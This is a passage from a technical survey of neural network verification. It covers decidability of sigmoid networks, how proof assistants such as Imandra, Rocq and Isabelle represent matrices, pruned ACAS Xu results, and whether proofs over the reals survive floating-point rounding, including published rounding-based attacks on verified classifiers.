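If q = 1, then σ(1) would be rational, which it isn't. Otherwise, Schanuel's conjecture applies to 1 and ln q, and it implies that at least two of 1, ln q, e and q are independent in the conjecture's sense. Since 1 and q are rational, those two must be ln q and e. But the equation above connects them by a polynomial, so if the conjecture is true, the tie cannot happen and refinement always stops. Without the conjecture, any answer refinement gives is still correct, but the theorem that settled the one-neuron case no longer guarantees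 an answer, because the second neuron's input is irrational.

Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's result. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, they show that every true statement in this language follows from a fairly simple set of axioms. These are the laws of arithmetic, order and exponents, together with the statements that exp is its own derivative and that every non-empty bounded set definable by a formula has a least upper bound. The decision procedure can then search through all possible proofs until it finds one of the statement or of its negation. The search always ends, but it may take an extremely long time.

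### Verifying sigmoid networks

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that Tarski's question is equivalent to one about neural networks. They consider questions of whether some input and its output satisfy a given condition, which usually describes a violation. An algorithm that answers all such questions for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU neurons exists exactly when real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable. NLReLU is a less common activation function, ln(max(0, x) + 1).

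In one direction, a question about a network becomes one about the exponential function if we replace each y = σ(t) with (eᵗ + 1)y = eᵗ and treat the other activation functions similarly.

The other direction has to express all of arithmetic with the exponential through networks, which multiply only by constants. The proof first builds a logarithm. A question can ask for numbers a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x, which in effect inverts the two functions. For x between 0 and 1,

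a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = (ln x − ln(1 − x)) − (ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)) + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the question can express multiplication, and with it the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). By another result of Macintyre and Wilkie, a procedure that decides questions about this function would also decide all of arithmetic with the exponential.

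The abstract names only sigmoid and tanh, but this second direction also needs NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave removing it to future work. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, their theorem shows that verification is decidable if arithmetic with the exponential is. It doesn't show the converse, so verifying these networks might be the easier problem. Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) found a similar equivalence for training in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*. Whether an algorithm can solve the training problem for sigmoid networks depends on the part of Tarski's question about "there is" statements. No algorithm can solve the training problem for networks that use sine as the activation function.

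Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are an exception. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verifying them is decidable under mild assumptions on their parameters. With one layer, substituting u = e^(−x) turns the neuron σ(2x) into 1/(1 + u²), so a condition on the network's output becomes a polynomial inequality in u, which Tarski's method can decide. A second layer contains terms such as e^(−1/(1 + u²)), which no such substitution removes.

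Allowing a small tolerance avoids the open problem. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, fix a tolerance δ and a region of bad outputs. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, even for networks with at most six neurons per layer. ReLU verification without a tolerance is also NP-complete, so in this sense the smooth functions are no harder.

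The gap between δ and 2δ removes the ties. A checker can confirm a "yes" by computing the output for a suitable rational input to within δ/4, which enclosures can do. A "no" guarantees that no output is in the bad region, but a "yes" may be a false alarm, since the nearest output may only come within 2δ of the region. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer but requires more precise calculation.

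## How should weights, matrices and layers be represented?

A layer computes Wx + b, and a proof assistant needs a data structure for the matrix W before it can calculate with W or prove anything about it. Programmers can store a matrix as a list of rows, a function from indices to entries, or a record that contains a table. Desmartin and colleagues built all three into CheckINN, their Imandra library for neural networks. The three representations suit different proofs, and one of them requires a matrix's dimensions to have the same type as its entries.

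### Lists and induction

In the list version, a matrix is a list of rows. Each row contains a neuron's bias followed by its weights, and the program puts a 1 in front of the input so that the weighted sum includes the bias. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) becomes the row [−2, 1, 1]. For the input (1, 1/2), the program takes the dot product of this row and [1, 1, 1/2] and gets −2 + 1 + 1/2 = −1/2, which ReLU turns into 0.

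Lists suit induction because every list is either empty or a first element followed by a shorter list. If a network is a list of layers, one can prove a theorem for any number of layers by proving it for no layers and showing that adding a layer preserves it. For the theorem that networks with positive weights are monotone, Imandra found six possible inductions and automatically selected a suitable one. Desmartin and colleagues had to supply two lemmas showing that a single layer gives positive outputs for positive inputs and never gives smaller outputs for larger inputs. The proof works for both integer and real weights.

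When a list has a fixed length, Imandra can also unfold all the recursion, which leaves only plain arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues used this on a network that classifies pictures of faces as happy or sad. Its last layer multiplies a list of n positive numbers by two lists of weights, one for each class, and the network picks the class with the larger sum. They call one of the n numbers extreme if it lies above the midpoint between their mean μ and maximum M, and they assume that all non-extreme numbers lie below μ.

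Suppose every weight is 0 or 1, and at each of the m extreme numbers "happy" has weight 1 and "sad" has weight 0. The extreme numbers put "happy" ahead by more than m(μ + M)/2, and the others can reduce its lead by at most (n − m)μ. So "happy" wins if m(μ + M)/2 ≥ (n − m)μ. This argument works for lists of any length, but Imandra didn't find a general proof. It unfolded the recursion to prove the statement for lists of eight numbers, the longest it could handle in 300 seconds.

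### Integer weights

Robustness questions concern one network of fixed size, so they need arithmetic rather than induction. With lists, even reading one entry takes several recursive steps. Imandra's usual search never finished on these questions, so Desmartin and colleagues rounded (quantised) the weights for its integer-only solver, `blast`. For two of the face pictures, `blast` proved standard and Lipschitz robustness and refuted classification robustness, taking roughly 90 to 120 seconds per question. These results are compatible because a small change in the scores can change which class scores highest.

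The pictures have 9 × 9 pixels, ε was 1, and the distance in the printed definition counts the pixels that differ. If every pixel is black or white, as Desmartin and colleagues suggest requiring, the ball contains only 82 pictures: the original and the 81 with one pixel changed. Running the network on each of them would also answer the question.

Integer inputs also leave gaps. Take

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1)

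and the claim that f(x) ≤ 0 for all x between 0 and 1. Since f(0) and f(1) are both 0, the claim is true for integers, but f(1/2) = 1. Linear properties of ReLU networks carry over from rational to real inputs, but not from integers, because there may be no integer between two bounds.

A ReLU network with rational weights can be given integer weights without rounding, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Let D be a common denominator of all the weights and biases. Multiplying every weight by D, the first layer's biases by D, the second layer's by D², and so on multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so the classification stays the same. But the numbers grow from layer to layer, while rounding keeps them small.

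### Functions and automatic proof

In the function version, a matrix is a function that returns the number of rows for `Rows`, the number of columns for `Cols`, and the entry in row i and column j for `Value (i, j)`. Looking up an entry takes one step. Operations such as transposing a matrix need no recursion, and only the sums in matrix products still require it.

This suits Imandra's automatic search, which expands an expression when a proof needs it and reuses earlier results. Desmartin and colleagues also gave Imandra two facts about ReLU: it returns x if x ≥ 0, and 0 if x ≤ 0. They then stopped Imandra from unfolding ReLU's definition, because otherwise every ReLU would have split the proof into two cases. With these changes, the standard search answered questions about compressed aircraft networks on which `blast` had never finished.

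### Real entries and real dimensions

The function returns values of the same type for every argument. This causes no trouble if the entries are integers, but if they are real numbers, the numbers of rows and columns are real numbers too.

Imandra accepts a recursive function only after proving that it always stops. Consider the function that adds up a matrix with two rows and three columns, counting both from 0. It visits the positions

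(1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0).

At each step, either the row number decreases, or it stays the same and the column number decreases. This must eventually stop if the numbers are natural numbers, but it can go on forever if they are real, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. The function subtracts 1 each time, but Imandra could not use that fact without help.

Desmartin and colleagues therefore defined a floor function, which rounds a non-negative real down to an integer. They proved that it preserves order and that adding 1 to a number always increases its floor. Imandra could then measure progress by the floors of the row and column numbers and accept the function.

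They also tried two ways to keep the dimensions as integers. The first attaches a label, `Int` or `Val`, to every value that the matrix returns. Every operation then has to check the label, which brings back the case analysis they wanted to avoid. The second uses a record with integer fields for the rows and columns and a table of real entries. Records had already been used to represent the rational neurons in Rocq. The table cannot be a function, because Imandra must test whether two records are equal, and no program can do that for functions in general. Operations on the table need recursion again, and with records Imandra finished none of the aircraft questions it had answered with functions.

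Rocq and Lean have dependent types, which let the type of a function's result depend on its argument. In these systems, the same function could return a natural number for `Rows` and a real number for `Value (i, j)`.

### ACAS Xu with a tenth of the weights

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made its networks a standard test for verification. The 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes and were meant to replace a table of over 2 gigabytes. Each has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

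Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, also works with linear equations and ReLU constraints instead of matrices. Its search allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them, and splits into cases only after five repairs of the same ReLU. It uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. It answered all eight simple test questions within the limit of four hours each, while the general solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none. Katz and colleagues attribute this to those solvers' exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLU. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for convolutional networks that builds on the same algorithm.

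Imandra could not handle the full networks with any of its matrix types. Desmartin and colleagues therefore pruned the networks by removing the 90% of weights closest to 0. They tested the pruned networks, which have real weights, on ten properties from *Reluplex*. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. The table shows how many networks had each result and the total times in seconds.

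| Property | Pruned: SAT / UNSAT / timeout | Time | Full: SAT / UNSAT / timeout | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 0 / 24 | 13,387 | 0 / 41 / 4 | 394,517 |
| 2 | 7 / 2 / 26 | 2,994 | 35 / 1 / 0 | 82,882 |
| 3 | 39 / 0 / 2 | 10,453 | 0 / 42 / 0 | 28,156 |
| 4 | 36 / 0 / 5 | 21,533 | 0 / 42 / 0 | 12,475 |
| 5 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 98 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 19,355 |
| 6 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 98 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 180,288 |
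| 7 | 0 / 0 / 1 | – | 0 / 0 / 1 | – |
| 8 | 0 / 0 / 1 | – | 1 / 0 / 0 | 40,102 |
| 9 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 109 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 99,634 |
| 10 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 637 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 19,944 |

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It reports SAT ("satisfiable") if it finds one, so the property is false for that network, and UNSAT if no such input exists, so the property is true. Desmartin and colleagues never define SAT, but they print their results next to Reluplex's, which suggests the same meaning. On that reading, Imandra found violations in 105 of 167 cases and proved the property in only 3. It would also mean that at least 39 pruned networks violate property 3, which all 42 full networks satisfy. However, Desmartin and colleagues write of verifying the pruned networks, which fits the opposite meaning better. Under either meaning, Imandra reached an answer in 108 cases.

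The times for the two sets of networks are not comparable, because a network with a tenth of the weights is a different function and requires much less calculation. Finding one violation can also be far quicker than ruling out all of them. The pruned networks were still slower on property 4, where each answer took 598 seconds on average, against 297 for the full networks.

The table's figures for the full networks come from *Reluplex*, but CheckINN copies them with mistakes. It adds four timeouts for property 2, gives 32 networks instead of 42 for property 4, and repeats the results for property 2 in the row for property 3. The last mistake matters most because it makes 35 full networks appear to violate property 3, which hides how much pruning may have changed them. CheckINN also gives two time limits, five minutes in the text and five hours in a caption. The five-minute limit cannot apply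 to the networks with real weights, because the answer for property 10 took 637 seconds.

Desmartin and colleagues also tested networks that they had both pruned and rounded to integers. They conclude that real weights do not make verification much slower. The real version took less than twice as long for properties 5 and 9, and half as long for property 6. For property 4, however, the average time for a SAT answer was 89 seconds with integer weights and 598 with real weights. The integer networks had a shorter time limit, which may have excluded their slow cases from the average. Rounding also changed the answer for property 10, from UNSAT to SAT.

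### A network as a list of affine pieces

Aleksandrov and Völlinger's Rocq procedure turns a ReLU network into one piecewise affine function, which it stores in a record with two fields. The first field is a list of pieces. Each piece has a polyhedron, stored as a list of constraints c·x ≤ d, and a matrix M and vector b such that the function equals Mx + b on that polyhedron. The second field is a proof that the pieces agree wherever their polyhedra overlap.

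ReLU has two pieces. One has the constraint x ≤ 0 and the value 0, and the other has the constraint −x ≤ 0 and the value x. They overlap only at x = 0, where both values are 0. The record cannot represent a step function from 0 to 1. The constraints cannot be strict, so both pieces would include the point where the step occurs, and they would have different values there.

The record doesn't require the pieces to cover every input. Even an empty list of pieces satisfies the condition about overlaps. The main theorem states that the piecewise function agrees with the network at every input that some piece covers. Showing that the pieces cover all the inputs takes a separate proof, which Aleksandrov and Völlinger leave open.

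Besides Coquelicot's derivatives, they give the `lra` tactic as a reason for using real numbers "instead of e.g. rationals or floats". But `lra` also works over the rationals, and none of the theorems in their paper involves a derivative. Using real numbers also makes the function harder to evaluate, because Rocq has to find a polyhedron that contains the input, and comparisons between its standard reals don't run. With rational numbers, the same search would be an ordinary program.

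Two operations build the function for a network. Composition feeds the output of one function into another. If the inner piece computes Mx + b and the outer one Ny + e, the combined piece computes NMx + Nb + e. Concatenation puts two functions side by side, each working on its own part of the input. It joins every piece of one function with every piece of the other and keeps both lists of constraints.

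For example, take the network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) and outputs y₁ = 2h₁ and y₂ = h₂ + 1/4. Concatenating the two ReLUs gives four pieces. Composing them with the affine maps before and after gives:

| Constraints | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 7/4 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 1/4 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 7/4 |
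| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

All inputs within 1/8 of (1, 1/2) satisfy the constraints x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, so `lra` can prove y₁ > y₂ for all of them from one row.

Each extra ReLU doubles the number of pieces, because each existing piece joins with both of the new ones. One ReLU has 2 pieces, two have 4, three have 8, and a layer of 50 has

2⁵⁰ = 1,125,899,906,842,624.

ACAS Xu has six hidden layers of that size. At one byte per piece, the list for a single layer would take up more than a petabyte.

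Most of these pieces are useless. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and 50 hyperplanes cut five-dimensional space into at most

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

regions, where the terms count the ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the hyperplanes. But the Rocq procedure keeps empty polyhedra. Its correctness theorem holds for networks of any size, although nobody could carry out the procedure on one as large as ACAS Xu. A solver avoids the list by creating cases only when it needs them. For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits in total for the 41 networks it settled.

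### Graphs and layers in Isabelle

In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2026) define networks in Isabelle both as graphs and as sequences of layers. The April 2026 version updates a development they first published in November 2025.

In the graph model, each neuron has an activation function, a bias and a numerical identifier, and each edge has a weight, a source and a target. Identifiers must increase along every edge, which rules out cycles and makes it easier to prove that calculations stop. The identifiers are natural numbers regardless of the weights' type, so real weights don't cause the kind of problem CheckINN had. The weights can have any type with suitable addition, multiplication and order, much as some libraries make tensors generic in their scalar type.

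The graph model collects a neuron's incoming signals in a set and pairs each signal with the identifier of the neuron it came from. A set keeps only one copy of equal elements, so without the identifiers, two signals of 3 would add up to 3 instead of 6.

The layer model resembles how machine learning software stores networks, and it has two variants, one using lists and one using matrices. Brucker and Stell recommend lists for verifying a particular network and matrices for theorems about networks in general. In CheckINN, lists were best for general theorems and worst for particular networks, so a data structure's advantages depend on the prover. Isabelle's matrix library also improves on CheckINN's functions by building a matrix from two natural numbers and a function from indices to entries, which keeps the dimensions separate from the entries. Brucker and Stell prove that the list and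 matrix variants are equivalent and that the graph model can express everything the layer models can.

Their activation functions include sigmoid and softmax, with alternatives that replace the exponential by the first few terms of its series. These alternatives use only arithmetic, but they can be far off. With terms up to x²/2, the replacement for sigmoid(4) is

1/(1 + 1 − 4 + 8) = 1/6,

while the true value is about 0.98.

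#### Importing a trained network

The command `import_TensorFlow` reads a network saved by TensorFlow.js, a version of Google's machine learning software for web browsers. TensorFlow.js saves the network's structure in a text file and its weights in a separate file of 32-bit numbers. The command combines the two files, defines the network in Isabelle and proves that the network meets the model's requirements.

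The conversion isn't exact. One imported weight is 6684626/10000000, which has a denominator of 5,000,000 in lowest terms. That isn't a power of two, so no 32-bit floating-point number equals the weight, and the import must have rounded it to a short decimal. Brucker and Stell check their imports by comparing Isabelle's outputs with TensorFlow's on test data, and for one network all the outputs agree to within a millionth. This check covers only particular inputs, so it doesn't prove that the import is right. Aleksandrov and Völlinger were working on a converter from ONNX, a common exchange format, with a Rocq-verified core.

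#### The verified examples

One example sorts pictures of 2 × 2 pixels into horizontal line, vertical line and no line. It has 16 hidden neurons with a step function, so it would not fit into the Rocq record. Isabelle reduces the whole network to a short formula. Pixel values run from 0 for white to 1 for black, and the output depends only on

m = x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀.

The network reports one kind of line if m is in (2.5, 3.5] or (11.5, 12.5], the other kind if m is in (4.5, 5.5] or (9.5, 10.5], and no line otherwise. For a black-and-white picture, m is the picture read as a binary number, and the four lines are 3, 12, 5 and 10.

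Brucker and Stell prove that exactly one class always gets the score 1, and that each line keeps its class under small changes to the pixels. In one of these proofs, x₃ and x₁ lie between 0.95 and 1, and x₂ and x₀ between 0 and 0.05. Then m is at most

1 + 4 + 2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.05 = 5.5,

which is exactly the limit. Exact arithmetic settles this case, while a rounding error could push m over the limit. The formula also exposes a weakness. A picture with x₁ = 3/4 and three white pixels has m = 3, so the network reports a line where there is only one grey pixel.

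The other example has nine inputs and sorts 3 × 3 pictures into four compass directions. Brucker and Stell use a method called `eval` to prove that it classifies four ideal pictures correctly. Like Lean's `native_decide`, `eval` requires trust in the compiler.

### Catching a wrong size

A matrix with two columns cannot multiply a vector with three entries. Aleksandrov and Völlinger include the dimensions in the types, so Rocq rejects such a product during type checking. The one exception is their output layer, which accepts any combination of input and output sizes, so the types don't catch a mismatch at the end of a network.

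Imandra has no dependent types. CheckINN's operations on matrices stored as lists therefore return either a result or an error value, such as "invalid dimensions", and every later operation has to handle the error. This makes the definitions longer and adds checks to each calculation. When CheckINN represents matrices as functions instead, it needs no such checks, because every entry outside a matrix's dimensions counts as 0. But a mismatch in dimensions can then go unnoticed. For example, multiplying the row (2, 5) by the vector (1, 1, 4) gives 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 7, which ignores the third input.

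Isabelle has no dependent types either, so Brucker and Stell have their networks return `Some` result or `None`. In their examples, they prove that the line network returns a result if and only if its input has four entries, and the compass network if and only if its input has nine. This gives much the same assurance as a type would, but each network needs its own proof.

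## Does a proof over the reals hold for the floating-point network that runs?

A proof over the reals does not by itself hold for the floating-point network, because the proof is about exact sums and products, and the deployed network rounds almost all of them. But one can often prove a bound on the total rounding error. If the highest-scoring class leads by more than this bound in exact arithmetic, it also has the highest score in the running program.

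### One rounding or two

In their paper on FloatLib, a Lean library for floating-point arithmetic, George and colleagues compute ax + b in a custom format with 16 significant bits, where

a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1.

The format stores all three numbers exactly. The exact product ax is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, so ax + b = −2⁻¹⁸. But numbers in this format are 2⁻¹⁶ apart just below 1, and the nearest one to the product is 1. A program that rounds after the multiplication therefore gets 1, and adding b gives 0. A fused multiply-add, which rounds only once, after the addition, returns −2⁻¹⁸.

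Suppose a perceptron outputs +1 if ax + b is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. For some values of a, x and b, a program that rounds the product and then the sum outputs +1, while one that rounds only the final result outputs −1. Both programs implement the same formula correctly, so a proof about the running perceptron has to specify where the program rounds.

### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such differences. They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They ran each network with five implementations of its convolution layers. They dimmed each of 32 test images per network until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust,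 then looked for an image within the permitted distance that the running network put in a different class.

They found one for 82 of the 320 combinations of image, network and implementation. The Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four implementations together failed in 50 of their 256 cases.

The attack works because MIPVerify accepts an image no matter how small the correct class's lead is, and rounding can reverse a tiny lead. Jia and Rinard succeeded whenever the worst image that MIPVerify found had a lead below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the running network.

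CROWN, a more conservative verifier, did better. It overestimates how far the scores can move, and it proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard could also get wrong results from CROWN when they could choose the network's weights. They also warn against verifying a radius of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999, because the effect of rounding may exceed that margin.

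MIPVerify's solver uses floating-point numbers, so some of these failures could be errors in the verifier. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) ruled this out by testing the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which makes no rounding errors. The certifier still certified inputs that the 32-bit network did not classify robustly. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found such inputs only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary images at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, found no false certificates.

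Murray then changed the networks so that large numbers entered the last layer and cancelled out there. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it leaves large rounding errors. The altered digit network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and Murray refuted 24 of these certificates. Murray also refuted 204 certificates for clothing images and 370 for colour photographs.

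So rounding seems to be a minor risk for ordinary networks at ordinary radii, but the risk is much greater when the network comes from an untrusted source.

### The order of addition

*No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verifiers bound the wrong output. A verifier's bounds can be correct for exact arithmetic and still exclude the deployed network's output, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in that order gives 2. Adding them in the order 2²⁴, 1, 1, −2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ each time.

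Interval arithmetic doesn't necessarily help. In the first order every step is exact, so the computed interval contains only 2, which is the exact sum but not the result of the second order. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed rounding mode if the program may add in any order. If the order is known and the interval calculation follows it with the same precision, the interval contains the computed result.

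To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built five versions of a digit classifier with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or on the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time instead of one, presumably because the software then added the numbers in a different order.

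In a test of ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 images, all ten detected the easiest of the three versions that depend on the order of addition, and four detected the second. None detected the hardest, or the version that depends on precision. The hardest version showed no faulty behavior in any of the eight computing environments tested, so missing it is a gap in the guarantee that nobody has yet seen in use.

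### What floating-point networks can compute

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, show how far the running network can be from its real-arithmetic counterpart. They prove that for any real-valued function f on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network returns the correctly rounded value of f at every floating-point input in that range. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

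Over the reals, a ReLU network cannot match a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/√2, because the network is continuous. There are only finitely many floating-point numbers, and none of them equals 1/√2, so a floating-point network only has to rise from 0 to 1 between the two neighbouring numbers on either side of 1/√2.

The theorem holds even when the activation function is the identity, σ(z) = z. Such a network is an affine map over the reals, but floating-point rounding makes its layers slightly non-linear, and Hwang and colleagues use that non-linearity to build the rest of their construction. The same weights can therefore define an affine function over the reals and almost any function in the running program. A proof about the real function doesn't establish anything about the program without a bound on the rounding error.

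Conversely, a network designed over the reals can fail when it runs. The network

½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x))

computes the smaller of x and y exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic with x = 1 and y = 2⁻²⁵, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so it returns 0 instead of 2⁻²⁵. (Hwang and colleagues print y = 2⁻²⁴, for which the network actually returns half the correct value.)

They also prove that for any robust classifier of floating-point inputs, there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions and can be proved robust using interval arithmetic. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this network. It also assumes that the program adds from left to right, and changing the order could change the function the network computes.

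### A bound on the rounding error

Murray's repair starts from a standard model of rounding. Let fl(x ∘ y) be the computed result of adding, subtracting or multiplying x and y. If it doesn't overflow, then

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η,

where |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ 2⁻¹⁵⁰. For 32-bit numbers rounded to the nearest value, u is 2⁻²⁴. The term η allows for products very close to 0, where the format has fewer significant bits left. It is 0 for additions and subtractions.

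Now consider a sum of n products, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The program rounds each product once. The product then takes part in at most n − 1 additions, each of which rounds again, so it picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Leaving out η, the computed sum is

Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ(1 + θⱼ), with |θⱼ| ≤ γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

The error is therefore at most γₙ times the sum of the absolute products, Σⱼ |wⱼxⱼ|. A neuron that reads a 28 × 28 image adds up 784 products, and

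γ₇₈₄ = (1 + 2⁻²⁴)⁷⁸⁴ − 1 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The terms from η add less than 10⁻⁴². If the pixels are between 0 and 1 and no weight is larger than 1/10 in absolute value, the products' absolute values add up to at most 78.4, so the error is below 0.0037. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because many of the rounding errors partly cancel.

This argument does not depend on the order of addition. For 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, treated as four products, the absolute values add up to 2²⁵ + 2 and the error bound is just over 8, which covers both results, 2 and 0. The bound is large because the terms are large, even though their sum is small, so it can also be used to detect networks in which large numbers cancel.

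### When the margin is large enough

Let y₁ and y₂ be the exact scores of two classes, and let the computed scores ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ differ from them by at most E₁ and E₂. Then

ŷ₁ − ŷ₂ ≥ (y₁ − y₂) − (E₁ + E₂).

If class 1 leads by more than E₁ + E₂ in exact arithmetic, it also leads in the running network. For robustness, this margin has to hold at every floating-point input in the ball.

Rounding barely weakens the guarantee for the small network from the beginning, with y₁ = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 1/4. Around the input (1, 1/2), class 1 leads by at least 3/4 − 4ε for every ε up to 3/16. In 32-bit arithmetic, the only rounding that affects the scores occurs when computing x₁ − x₂, and this difference is at most 7/8. Doubling is exact, and the second neuron still outputs 0, so the total error is at most 2 × (7/8) × 2⁻²⁴, or about 10⁻⁷. The real-valued proof gives robustness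 for every ε below 3/16, and the floating-point guarantee lowers that limit by less than 3 × 10⁻⁸.

In a deeper network, the error of one layer enters the next. If a layer's inputs are off by at most D in Euclidean distance, multiplying them by the weight matrix W gives an error of at most ‖W‖D, where ‖W‖ is the operator norm. The layer also adds its own rounding error, which grows with the size of its inputs. ReLU neither rounds nor increases distances. Murray repeats this calculation for each layer to obtain an error bound for each pair of classes.

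To cover a whole ball, Murray combines these bounds with the Lipschitz constant L of the real margin. The test is

m̂ > Lε + E + E′,

where m̂ is the lead that the running network computes at the centre of the ball, E bounds the error of the lead at the centre, and E′ bounds it at any other input in the ball. The proof goes from the computed lead to the exact one at the centre, which costs E. It then moves to another input in exact arithmetic, which costs at most Lε, and returns to the computed lead there, which costs E′. The detour is necessary because rounding can change a computed score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so L need not be valid for the running network.

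The theorem depends on several assumptions about how the network runs:

- Order: the bound on paper holds for any order of addition, but the machine-checked version fixes one order.
- Overflow: no result may exceed the largest finite number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray checks this for the whole ball, layer by layer, with two inequalities per layer.
- Activation functions: they must not round. ReLU satisfies this, but sigmoid and tanh do not, so the theorem excludes them.
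- Very small numbers: the program must not replace them with 0, as TensorFlow does in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray extends the theorem to such programs on paper only.

Szász and colleagues expected any verifier for deployed networks to need strong assumptions, and suggested that a fixed, known order of operations would help greatly. Murray's theorem shows that for sums of products, the order need not be known if the number format is known. The theorem doesn't cover every fast algorithm. For example, the Winograd method rearranges the products, and Jia and Rinard point out that an error analysis for direct sums would have to change to cover it.

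### What the guarantee costs

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier accepted for six 32-bit networks. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Network | Exact arithmetic | Floating point | Floating point, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
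| Colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. The difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit runs, plus the tiny error bound for the 64-bit run, gives a much better estimate of the 32-bit error at that input. The 64-bit run also shows the actual size of the numbers inside the network.

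The network for colour photographs lost the most, although the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 percentage points. Each photograph has 3,072 input values, and the photographs' length as vectors is about 207 times the radius ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the change that the exact certificate allows for grows with ε. The certifier accepted nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

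It also rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier attacks. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, assuming a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

The certifier's own calculations must also be safe from rounding error. Tobler and colleagues bound operator norms with exact fractions, which takes tens of hours for the photograph network. Murray does the expensive multiplications in 64-bit floating point and adds a proved allowance for rounding, which takes 19.5 seconds. The two methods' results agree to about ten digits on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues used.

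### Rounding as a function on the real numbers

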